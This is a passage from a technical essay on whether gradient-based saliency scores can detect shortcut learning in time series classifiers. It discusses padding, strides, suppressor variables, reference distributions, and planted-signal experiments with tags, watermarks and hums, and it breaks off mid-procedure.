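Networks also learn to detect the border. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that image models devote between 1% and 3% of their complexity to it. A high value next to the border might be easier for a network with such detectors to learn than the same value in mid-series, which would make the scores for spikes at the first step unusually high. The border alone evidently doesn't cause alarms, since no clean model set one off.

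Layers that skip positions produce a different pattern in the gradient. A strided layer moves its window two positions at a time, so some inputs are multiplied by different weights, or fewer of them, than their neighbours. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) illustrates this with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a single strided filter whose four weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1. The gradient is −1 at every pixel multiplied by the negative weight and 1 everywhere else, which forms a regular grid unrelated to the image. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) points out that when a strided filter is one pixel wide, as some are in ResNets, only a quarter of the pixels receive any gradient through that layer. In a series, half of the steps would receive one.

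Averaging over a class doesn't remove such a grid, because it lies in the same place for every series. But if every other step lost its gradient and the rest kept theirs, the score would at most double, from 0.036 to about 0.07 for a clean GunPoint model.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced similar patterns to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window. They found much the same trend in an untrained ResNet50. This kind of concentration is easy to recognise because it is present before the network has seen any data.

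The problem is more serious for recurrent networks, which read a series one step at a time and carry a memory forward. The gradient for an early step has to pass back through every later one. If each step back multiplies the gradient by a factor r below 1, the last step of a long series holds a share of 1 − r. A factor of 0.8 gives a score of 0.20, and any factor below 0.85 triggers an alarm at the last step, whatever the network has learned.

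Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that this happens even in the LSTM, a recurrent network with gates meant to preserve memory. They generated series of 100 steps and 100 channels, with random noise everywhere and a signal only between steps 30 and 70. The LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the middle steps. Yet its gradient map had an overlap of 0.000 with the signal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is strict, and even a signal in the last 30 steps gave only 0.019. Still, an alarm in such a network would probably point to one of the last steps whether or not there was a shortcut.

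### Training that makes gradients sparse

Two networks with the same architecture and data can also differ in gradient concentration because of how they were trained. Adversarial training is the best-documented case. In a linear classifier, an attacker who may change every input value by up to η can lower the margin of a correct answer by η · Σ|wₜ|, where the weights wₜ are also the input gradients. Training against this attacker therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, which tends to push many of them to zero and leave a few large ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close relative of adversarial training, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and ever weaker attacks.

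Measurements on deeper networks are consistent with this. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found that using adversarial instead of ordinary training raised the Gini index of plain gradients from 0.54 to 0.74 on pictures of clothing and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a small selection of everyday photographs. They used a much weaker attack on ImageNette, which may explain the smaller increase there.

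Some training methods explicitly encourage concentration. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) adds a term to the loss that rewards a high Gini index of the average attributions. The reward is greatest when one input has all the attribution, which in a gradient profile would be a SAG score of 1.

In these cases the concentration may be real. A network trained to use few inputs probably does rely on few inputs, and its gradient correctly reflects this. But a high score is then the expected result of the training method, so a threshold taken from ordinary networks no longer identifies unusual ones. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, adversarial training also made gradients a better guide to useful pixels. Anyone who uses it for that reason has to set a new threshold.

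### Building a reference distribution

Since length, architecture and training all shift the score, the safest comparison is with networks that share all three. Adebayo and colleagues supplied the tools for this, though for another purpose. Their sanity checks, which plain gradients passed, randomise a network in two ways:

1. **Untrained weights.** Replace the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer from the output down, and compute the maps again.
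2. **Permuted labels.** Shuffle the labels of the training series and train a new network until it has memorised them. Adebayo and colleagues required more than 95% accuracy on the training data, while accuracy on test data stayed at chance.

The same randomised networks can serve as a reference for the SAG score, because they show how high it gets when there is no shortcut to learn.

Untrained networks take almost no compute, since each needs only one backward pass per series. They reveal concentration that comes from the length of the series, strides or padding, but not what training adds. Networks trained on permuted labels take more compute but are more informative. They are trained on the same series, including any spike, but shuffling the labels makes the spike about equally common in both classes. If their scores are as high as the suspect network's, the score may only reflect an odd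 value in the data.

To turn this into a test, take the higher of the two class scores for the suspect network and for each of n reference networks. If b of the references score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(n + 1).

If none of 19 reference networks reaches the suspect's score, p is 1/20, or 5%. Lowering p to 1% takes 99 reference networks, again with none reaching that score. Training 99 large networks would take a lot of computation, but the training sets in the SAG experiment have at most 1,000 series.

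The suspect network also needs to be trained several times on its real labels. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that different initial weights can produce very different saliency maps. One could train five networks and use their median score, as long as each reference value is also a median of five.

A low p-value shows that the profile is more concentrated than it would be if the labels carried no information. A healthy network can also produce a low p-value if it has learned a real feature that is only a few steps wide. The ideal reference would be healthy networks trained on the same kind of data, but anyone who had those would have little need for the test.

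### A detector with published false-alarm rates

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a shortcut detector built around a reference population. The method, counterfactual modality attribution, tests whether the image or the text drives a prediction in classifiers that take both. It searches for small edits to both that change the prediction, then restores the original image, the original text or both, and records the log-odds of the original prediction.

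Suppose the log-odds are −2 for the edited pair, 3 with only the original image restored, −1 with only the original text restored, and 5 with both restored. The image then contributes 3 − (−2) = 5 and the text contributes −1 − (−2) = 1. Restoring both raises the log-odds by 7, so the remaining 1 comes from the interaction between image and text.

These three numbers are an input's profile. The method measures the distance from the profile to its 25th nearest neighbour in a reference population, then ranks that distance using the p-value formula above. A person reviews any input with a low rank.

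Hasić and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with short texts and on radiology images with reports, after planting shortcuts in both. The radiology shortcut was a hospital marker in the image. They report the share of inputs flagged at three thresholds:

| Rank threshold | Digits, no shortcut | Digits, image shortcut | Digits, text shortcut | Radiology, no shortcut | Radiology, image shortcut |
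|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 86.1% | 61.9% | 0% | 93.3% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 100% | 73.8% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 4.4% | 100% | 81.0% | 6.7% | 100% |

This shows how many more false alarms come with each additional detection, but the false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 15 digit inputs and 10 radiology inputs without a shortcut. The method that gave an upper bound of about 12% for the SAG score gives an upper bound of 18% when there are no false alarms among 15 inputs, and 26% when there are none among 10. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that their ranks carry no formal guarantee, because they used the same population to fit the method and to calibrate it.

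Comparing a profile with a reference population doesn't make up for a weak measure. Hasić and colleagues ran the same procedure with an attribution method that multiplies each gradient by its input value. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, this version scored 0.713 for the digits and 0.460 for the radiology images, while their own method scored 0.987 and 1.000.

They also warn that a common shortcut may look typical. Their reference populations contained only four examples of each shortcut, too few for one to have 25 close neighbours of its own kind. The same problem can arise when a suspect time series network is compared with others trained on the same data and labels. If the data contain a spike, all of these networks have probably learned it, and the suspect network's score will look normal. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between spike and class, so a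 reference made from permuted labels doesn't hide the shortcut in this way.

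## Single time steps that matter without being shortcuts

Suppose a network's score is far above those of its reference networks, and replacing the value at the peak changes most of its decisions. The network clearly relies on that one time step, but contrary to premise 4, it may not have learned a shortcut. The step may hold a brief but genuine feature of the class, or a value that is unrelated to the class and only helps the network interpret the other values.

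### Brief features

Some real differences between classes are brief. The sharpest wave of a heartbeat lasts about a tenth of a second, and when someone switches on a household appliance, its power reading can jump from one measurement to the next.

A network that reacts only to a feature w steps wide, in a fixed position, scores about 1/w, so whether the feature sets off an alarm can depend on the sampling rate. At 250 measurements per second, a wave lasting a tenth of a second covers 25 steps, and the score is about 0.04. At 60 measurements per second, it covers 6 steps and the score is about 0.17, enough for an alarm, even though the heart and the rule the network has learned are the same.

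ItalyPowerDemand has an especially low sampling rate. According to aeon's *Provided datasets*, the documentation of a Python time series library, the task is to tell days between October and March from days between April and September. Each series has 24 values, so an hour is a single step. If people turn on their lights at six in winter and at eight in summer, the difference covers just two steps. (The clean model's near-alarm is no evidence that the network found such a feature, since noise would score about as high.)

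The clean FreezerRegularTrain model is a better candidate. A gradient spread evenly over about ten of the 301 time steps would produce the same scores. A freezer switching on could explain that concentration, but this is a guess, because Ibarra and colleagues don't report where in the series the two classes differ.

Suppose the Italian electricity meters keep standard time all year. When the clocks go forward in spring, people get up an hour earlier by the meter, so demand at 6 a.m. rises. A network could tell summer days from winter days fairly well from that value alone. Whether this is a shortcut depends on whether Italy keeps changing its clocks, because the value would predict the season much less well if Italy stopped. The network, its training data and its gradients are the same in both cases.

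The same is true of every other attribution method, since each computes its result from the network and existing data. An alarm can still save work by narrowing the search to one time step, but someone who knows electricity meters has to judge what the value there means.

### Shortcuts in packet headers

Internet traffic has real examples of suspicious features in fixed positions. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that read the raw bytes of encrypted packets and try to determine, for instance, which app or malware sent them. Encryption hides a packet's content but not the header in front of it, where the sender's and receiver's addresses and port numbers nearly always occupy the same bytes.

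Wang and colleagues ranked the fields by how strongly each is associated with the label, without using a classifier. Addresses and ports came near the top in all three of the tasks they studied. Such fields can identify an app in one set of recordings and become useless when the network assigns new addresses. To see how much they matter, the researchers measured accuracy with various fields randomised or set to zero. These are the results for NetMamba, a neural network for classifying traffic:

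| Data set | All fields | Addresses and ports randomised | Server name set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (apps) | 94.7% | 91.6% | 92.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (apps) | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN traffic) | 88.5% | 78.2% | 88.6% |
| SurfsharkVPN (VPN traffic) | 96.2% | 91.6% | 97.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 (malware) | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware (malware) | 39.1% | 25.5% | 37.9% |

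Addresses and ports clearly help on some of these data sets, though removing them often lowers accuracy only slightly. Setting the server name to zero raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six data sets in Wang and colleagues' table, although they write that removing it also lowers accuracy consistently.

Even a network that relied entirely on addresses and ports might not trigger the SAG test. In IPv4, two addresses and two ports take up 12 bytes. A gradient spread evenly over those bytes in a single packet would give a score of 1/12, or 0.083.

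The server name, which identifies the website or service a device is connecting to, illustrates the problem with premise 4. Wang and colleagues consider it a valid signal for identifying apps but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware makers can change it to avoid detection. They add that fields such as addresses may be useful in an industrial network whose layout never changes.

They found better evidence about which fields are stable by comparing recordings of the same apps on a fast, reliable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. The distribution of TCP window size, a header field, differed greatly between the two (a divergence of 2.36), while that of packet length hardly changed (0.06). Gradients from a classifier trained only on the fast connection could not have revealed this difference.

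### A sensor offset

The other exception to premise 4 is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a sensor adds an unknown offset d to all its measurements. The offset varies between recordings and is independent of the class. Each recording starts just before the event of interest, so the first step contains only the offset. The later steps also contain the class signal s, which is 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0:

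x₁ = d, and xₜ = s + d for t = 2, …, T.

A sound classifier subtracts the first step from the mean of the others:

m = (x₂ + … + x_T)/(T − 1) − x₁ = s.

This margin classifies every series correctly. Its gradient is −1 at the first step and 1/(T − 1) at each of the other T − 1 steps, so the absolute values add up to 2. The SAG score is therefore 0.5 in both classes, whatever the length of the series. That is well above any score in the SAG experiment, yet classifying the series by the first step alone would be right only half the time.

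Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It carries no information about the label by itself, but the network relies on it to remove noise from inputs that do. If d is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, the best a classifier can do without the first step is to use the sign of s + d, which is correct 63% of the time. A user who mistook the suppressor for a shortcut, deleted the first step and retrained the network would reduce its accuracy from 100% to 63%.

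The example is deliberately extreme, since 0.5 is the highest score a linear classifier can get if it ignores a common offset. Its weights must add up to zero, so no single weight can be larger in magnitude than all the others combined. Most real recordings would also have more than one step before the event. If the classifier subtracts the average of b such steps, each holds 0.5/b of the gradient. Three steps would still trigger an alarm, at 0.167 each, but four would not, at 0.125.

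Rescaling each series to a mean of zero removes the offset, and therefore the suppressor. Dau, Keogh and colleagues (2018) explain in their guide to the collection, *UCR Time Series Classification Archive*, that its 85 older data sets are rescaled this way. They left the 43 data sets added in 2018 as they were unless the donors had already rescaled them, so some of these could still contain an offset.

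In this example, however, rescaling doesn't prevent the alarm. With 150 steps, the rescaled first value is −12.2 in class 1 and 12.2 in class 0, while every other value is 0.08 or −0.08. The first step now identifies the class perfectly. A linear classifier trained from zero weights ends up with weights proportional to these values, which again gives a score of 0.5. Rescaling has turned the suppressor into a brief feature, which is legitimate because it reflects the jump from the baseline to the class signal.

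### How attribution methods treat suppressors

Brain researchers have the same problem when they train a linear classifier on recordings from many channels and assume that the channels with large weights are the ones involved in a mental task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that this can be wrong. In one example, two channels have correlated noise, but only the first differs between the classes. The first channel's correlation with the label is 0.83, and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the label at 0.92.

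Another of their examples resembles the sensor offset. A classifier that detects the brain's response to a stimulus may compare the activity before and after the stimulus, and so put large weights on both intervals. Someone who took large weights to mark where the classes differ would wrongly conclude that the activity before the stimulus differs between them.

Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between that channel and the classifier's output, which they call an activation pattern. In the offset example, the output is s, so the covariance is Cov(d, s) = 0 at the first step and Cov(s + d, s) = 1 at every other step (if the classes are equally large). With 150 steps, the largest share is then 1/149, or 0.7%, which no longer suggests a shortcut. The correction applies to linear models, and they warn that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret.

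*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) made statistical association with the label a requirement for a feature to be important.

 

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, checked many attribution methods against this requirement. They used two features with correlated noise, only the first of which depends on the class, and derived a formula for each method's result. The best classifier has the weights w₁ and w₂ with

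w₂/w₁ = −c · σ₁/σ₂,

where c is the correlation of the noise and σ₁ and σ₂ are its standard deviations in the two features. With the values in one of their plots (c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5), the ratio is −1.01, so a gradient map would rate the suppressor as highly as the informative feature.

Integrated gradients, LIME and several other popular methods also assigned importance to the suppressor. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows. With the same numbers, the formulas imply that shuffling the suppressor raises the squared error about a quarter as much as shuffling the informative feature. Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature, so better evidence of reliance would not show whether a step is a suppressor.

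Activation patterns and three other methods gave the suppressor exactly zero credit. Wilming and colleagues attribute this to the methods' use of correlations in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version of SHAP, a method based on game theory, also uses those correlations but still gave the suppressor credit.

The analysis covers only a linear problem with two features, and Wilming and colleagues don't expect real suppressors to be perfectly independent of the label. The analysis also doesn't show how often a suppressor occupies a single time step. None of the 24 clean models in the SAG experiment triggered an alarm, so strong cases of this are probably uncommon in similar data.

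### What an attribution should report

One can reply that an explanation should report every input the network uses, whether or not that input is informative. The classifier in the offset example uses the first step, and a map that showed zero there would hide a weakness. If a new sensor recorded a zero at the first step but still added the offset to the others, accuracy would fall to 63%.

Although Haufe and Wilming are among its authors, *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) grants that attributions crediting suppressors could still reflect what a model has learned. But it argues that attributions can help with quality assurance only if they respond to information about the label, and its experiments with watermarked pictures suggest that popular methods respond mainly to something else.

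The association requirement concerns where the data contain information about the label, while gradients and tests of reliance concern what the network's output depends on. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with two users of brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which tissue is involved in a mental function, so a large weight on a suppressor could be disastrously misleading. An engineer building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate mainly needs accurate predictions, so can welcome a suppressor that improves them.

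Anyone looking for shortcuts needs both answers, because association alone would also cause false alarms. In the 16 data sets that Ibarra and colleagues left out, the planted spike and the network's output both vary with the label, so an activation pattern could peak at the spike even if the network did not use it.

| Value at one time step | Network relies on it | Predicts the label in training | Predicts the label in use | Shortcut |
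|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted spike that the network learned | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Planted spike that the network ignored | no | yes | no | no |
| Real wave of a heartbeat | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sensor offset | yes | no | no | no |

A user can often recognise a suppressor by comparing the values at the flagged step in the two classes, since the distributions should be the same. But this comparison can also miss a real shortcut that consists of two values. Suppose a recording fault gives the first two steps the same sign in class 1 and opposite signs in class 0, with positive and negative values equally common at each step. Neither step predicts the label by itself, but together they identify it perfectly. Wang and colleagues assume that any field a model exploits as a shortcut is associated with the label on its own, so their ranking could also miss such a pair.

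## False alarms and misses in tests with planted signals

Experiments with planted signals show how often a test fails better than invented examples do, because the researchers know whether the network relies on the signal. Ibarra and colleagues planted a spike at a single time step, the kind of shortcut their score is meant to detect. Other researchers have planted signals that the network ignored, signals that covered the whole input, and signals that were missing from the data they later examined. Nearly all of them worked with pictures or text, and few used plain gradients, so it isn't obvious what their results mean for the SAG score.

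### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and tell ten dog breeds apart. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of a single class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag marked the class "pre-puberty".

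The experimenters measured whether each network relied on the signal before they looked at any explanation. They took pictures that didn't contain the signal and that the network didn't assign to the marked class, added the signal, and counted how many the network then assigned to that class. The spurious score is the fraction that switched. If 90 out of 100 hand X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" once they carry the tag, the score is 0.9. The experimenters counted networks above 0.85 as reliant, and networks below 0.1 for every class and all three signals as normal.

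This is a more direct check than the loss curves that Ibarra and colleagues used, because only the signal changes between the two predictions. They could have computed the same score for all 40 of their spiked models by adding the spike to test series, which would also have given them a numerical rule for which data sets to leave out.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared gradient maps using a measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The next table gives their results for plain gradients. The "ideal map" marks only the planted signal.

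| Maps compared | Tag, hands | Tag, knees | Tag, dogs | Blur, hands | Blur, knees | Blur, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant network and ideal map, signal present | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Normal network and ideal map, signal present | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 | – | – | – |
| Reliant and normal network, signal present | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Reliant and normal network, signal absent | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

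The top row shows how well gradients find a signal when the user examines the right pictures. Gradients did moderately well with the tag and the stripes but badly with the blur, although the networks relied on all three. The blur values are less certain because another table in the same paper gives 0.70 instead of 0.21 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands.

The second row matters more for false alarms. The normal networks hardly ever changed their decision because of a tag, yet their maps of tagged pictures also resembled the ideal map. For hand and knee pictures, the reliant networks' maps were closer to it by only 0.09, and for dog pictures, the normal networks' maps were slightly closer. Some of this similarity probably comes from areas that are blank in both maps, but that doesn't help a user who has to tell the two kinds of network apart. A user who saw a bright tag in a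 single map would learn little about whether the network relied on it.

Nobody has reported the corresponding figure for the SAG score. Ibarra and colleagues computed the clean models' scores on clean series and the spiked models' scores on spiked series, so both the network and the data changed. One could separate their effects by adding the spike to GunPoint's class 1 series and computing the clean model's score on them. If that score exceeded 0.15, an unusual value in the data would be enough to cause a false alarm. The check requires one backward pass per series and no retraining.

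The bottom row of the table concerns users who don't know about the signal and examine only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such users can't discover the tag or the stripes from the maps. The values of 0.32 to 0.42 don't quite establish this on their own, since they mean that the maps of reliant and normal networks looked rather different. But the maps of two normal networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, and the paper gives no such comparison. In any case, a user normally has only one network and wouldn't know which of its peculiarities to worry about.

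### Two hundred people with explanations

Because similarity between maps may not reflect what people see in them, Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants saw a dog breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals.

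| Median rating | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Reliant, no warning | Reliant, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of a picture, so it is similar but not identical to plain gradients. It made people more cautious about the reliant network, with a median rating of 3 instead of 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and even the people who had been looking for a spurious signal didn't reject the network.

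They did so only with TCAV, which tests a concept that the user supplies. The user collects example pictures of, say, a hospital tag, and TCAV measures how a class's score changes when the network's internal representation moves towards "tag". This works well for confirming a suspicion, but the user has to think of the tag first.

The SAG score avoids part of this problem because it raises an alarm automatically, so nobody has to notice a bright spot in a map. Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attribution maps on inputs that contain the signal and for the class that the signal marks. The SAG score meets both conditions even if the user suspects nothing, because it covers every training series and both classes. But it can't show whether the network relies on the flagged step, which the participants in this study evidently found hard to judge from a map. Adebayo and colleagues say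 it is unclear whether their findings extend to time series.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The tag experiments leave open whether maps mark a signal because the network learned something from it or just because it stands out. Clark and colleagues separated these explanations with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the data, which differed in how they used a pale, translucent watermark:

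- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped to predict the class.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it was useless for prediction.
- In the version without watermarks, the networks never saw one during training.

The confounded and balanced versions contain the same number of watermarks and differ only in how the watermarks are linked to the class. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks on each version and measured their AUROC, the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher dog score than a random cat picture. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92 on pictures with the same link between watermark and class, but 0.79 on balanced pictures. Networks trained on the balanced version scored about 0.89 on both. The confounded networks had therefore learned a shortcut, but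 they also used other features, since they still did far better than guessing on balanced pictures.

To measure how strongly the explanations highlighted the watermark, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels under it by the average importance of all pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means the average watermark pixel gets twice as much importance as the average pixel in the picture. The table shows the results for pictures with a watermark, averaged over cats and dogs.

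| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks that never saw a watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (ε) | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (αβ) | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Edge filter, no network involved | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored close to 1. So every method assigned the watermark extra importance wherever it was visible, regardless of what the network had learned about it. The values were highest for networks trained without watermarks, and no threshold on them could pick out the confounded networks. Even an edge-detection filter, which uses no information from a network, produced a similar value.

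Clark and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in importance each factor explained. The presence of a watermark in the examined picture explained 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

That last figure makes the maps look somewhat worse than they are, because the calculation pools pictures with and without a watermark, and the presence of the watermark outweighs every other effect. For watermarked pictures alone, the published averages and standard errors suggest that a random integrated gradients map from the confounded networks gives the watermark more importance than one from the balanced networks about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rough estimate assumes normally distributed values, each of which is already an average over five networks. The maps therefore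 contain some information about what the networks learned, but far too little to judge a single network.

The confounded networks also had less to gain from relying on the watermark than they would have from a perfect cue. Classifying the pictures by watermark alone would be right 80% of the time, and the animals were at least as informative. The balanced networks may have needed to respond to the watermark in order to discount it, as with a suppressor. A stronger shortcut might have produced a larger difference between the confounded and balanced networks.

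The result undermines the common view that the bright photographer's tag in the map of the horse pictures is enough to prove that the classifier relied on it. The conclusion about that classifier still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut out the tag and pasted it onto a picture of a car.

### Whether plain gradients have the same weakness

Clark and colleagues did not include plain gradients among the five methods they tested, and there is good reason to think plain gradients would behave differently. Integrated gradients, unlike plain gradients, multiply by the difference between a pixel's value and the baseline. The baseline here was black, so this factor was large for the watermark's pale pixels. Gradient SHAP and the ε version of relevance propagation also depend heavily on pixel values.

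Clark and colleagues checked this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black, and training new networks. The pictures contained the same information as before, and the networks classified them equally well. But Gradient SHAP and the ε version gave the watermark's area *less* importance when the watermark was there than when it wasn't. Integrated gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks.

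The plain gradient doesn't have this problem, as a linear network shows. If a pixel of value 0.9 has weight w, it contributes 0.9w to the margin, which is also its attribution when we multiply gradient by value. After the reversal, the pixel has value 0.1. An equivalent network gives it weight −w and adds a constant, so the attribution shrinks to 0.1w in size. The gradient only changes sign, so the SAG score, which takes absolute values, would stay the same.

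Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel value either, and it gave the watermark extra importance under both colour codes. But it is a poor substitute for the plain gradient because it discards negative values during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier work that found methods of this type can be insensitive to what the network's higher layers have learned.

So the watermark experiment is only indirect evidence about the SAG score. The more relevant evidence still comes from the normal networks of Adebayo and colleagues, whose plain gradients resembled a map of the tag nearly as much as those of the reliant networks did. A conspicuous value could also plausibly attract gradient in a network like ResNet18, because max-pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window. A tall spike could then receive gradient that would otherwise have gone to its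 neighbours, even if the network had learned nothing about the spike, as long as it used that part of the series.

However, the worst cases in the watermark table can't occur when the SAG score is used as intended. They come from networks that trained without watermarks and were then examined with them, but the SAG score uses the series on which the network trained. The relevant comparison for the SAG score is therefore between the confounded and the balanced networks.

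That comparison would be easy to make with spikes. One could train one network with a spike planted in 80% of the class 1 series and 20% of the class 0 series, and another with a spike planted in half of each class. If both networks set off the alarm equally often, the score would be detecting conspicuous values rather than shortcuts. Clark and colleagues' design suits this question better than Ibarra and colleagues' design because both networks are trained on the same number of spikes.

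### Shortcuts spread over the whole series

Premise 5, that a network with a shortcut gets a high score, fails most plainly when the shortcut has no particular place in time.

Suppose that a machine was running during all the class 1 recordings and added a faint hum to them, a sine wave that completes k cycles over T time steps and always starts at the same point. A simple way to detect it is to multiply the series by the same wave and add up the products:

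m = a · Σₜ xₜ · sin(2πkt/T).

The gradient at step t is then a · sin(2πkt/T), so the gradient is itself a sine wave. Its largest absolute value is about a. The absolute value of a sine averages 2/π over full cycles, so the sum over all steps is about 2aT/π. Since the margin is linear, both classes have the score

SAG ≈ a/(2aT/π) = π/(2T).

For a series of 150 steps, the score is 0.01, although the network relies only on the hum. The score could reach the threshold of 0.15 only in series of about ten steps or fewer. In ItalyPowerDemand, which has the shortest series of the 24 data sets, it would be 0.07.

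Other cues without a fixed place in time do no better. The table assumes a linear network that relies on the cue alone.

| Cue in a series of 150 steps | Gradient profile | SAG score |
|---|---|---|
| Every value slightly higher in one class | flat | 1/T = 0.007 |
| Hum that always starts at the same point | waves | π/(2T) = 0.010 |
| Steady upward drift in one class | highest at both ends, zero in the middle | 2/T = 0.013 |
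| Spike at one fixed step | a single peak | 1 |

The top three scores are all below 0.024, the score expected from pure noise at this length. An unusually low score could therefore be a reason to look at the profile, but the published test flags only high ones.

A hum that starts at a different point in each recording is harder still to find. The network can't match it against one fixed wave, so it has to measure how strong that frequency is overall, for instance with

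m = (Σₜ xₜ · sin ωt)² + (Σₜ xₜ · cos ωt)²,

where ω is 2πk/T. For a recording that contains the hum A · sin(ωt + φ), the gradient works out to AT · sin(ωt + φ). It follows the hum in that particular recording. If the starting point φ varies evenly between recordings, the waves cancel in the class average. The SAG score then depends entirely on whatever else the network uses, and the shortcut leaves no trace in it.

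A simple remedy for a hum with a fixed starting point is to convert the loss gradient from time steps to frequencies before computing the SAG score, though nobody seems to have tried this. If the waves bₖ(t) have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the gradient with respect to the strength of wave k is Σₜ bₖ(t) · ∂L/∂xₜ. The linear hum detector then has its whole gradient on one wave and scores 1. A network that relies on a single spike scores only about 0.01, because a spike contains all frequencies. The two versions of the score would therefore detect different shortcuts, and the second takes almost no extra computation. Using both adds another chance of a false alarm, so the second would need its own threshold.

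Of the signals that Adebayo and colleagues planted, blur is the most similar to such cues, and gradients performed worst on it in their tests. The equivalent in a time series would be a recording device that smooths its measurements slightly more than other devices do. A network might recognise the device by the size of the jumps between consecutive values, but the jumps go up in some series and down in others, so their gradients would mostly cancel too.

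Clark and colleagues tested a cue of this kind. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version relied on lightness much more than the other networks had relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures.

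The researchers then measured what share of the importance each method gave to the lightness values. For four of the five methods, this share was higher for bright pictures and lower for dark ones, whatever the network had learned about lightness. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in ordinary ones, but only in the confounded networks, as a useful method should.

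This task was easier than finding a hum in a time series because the experimenters gave lightness its own set of input values, which the methods could identify. In a single-channel series, the overall level, the drift and the hum are all mixed into the same values.

### Shortcuts missing from the examined data

A test can also miss a signal because the signal isn't in the data that the user examines. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in a training set of sheep and cows, but left the test pictures unchanged. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and then misclassified many of the sheep in the test pictures as cows. Bacha and George examined one of these mistakes with Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark the important regions.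 The map highlighted mainly the sheep, and nothing in it indicated that a red square was missing.

Their own method goes back to the training data:

1. For the misclassified test picture, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. Do the same for every training picture.
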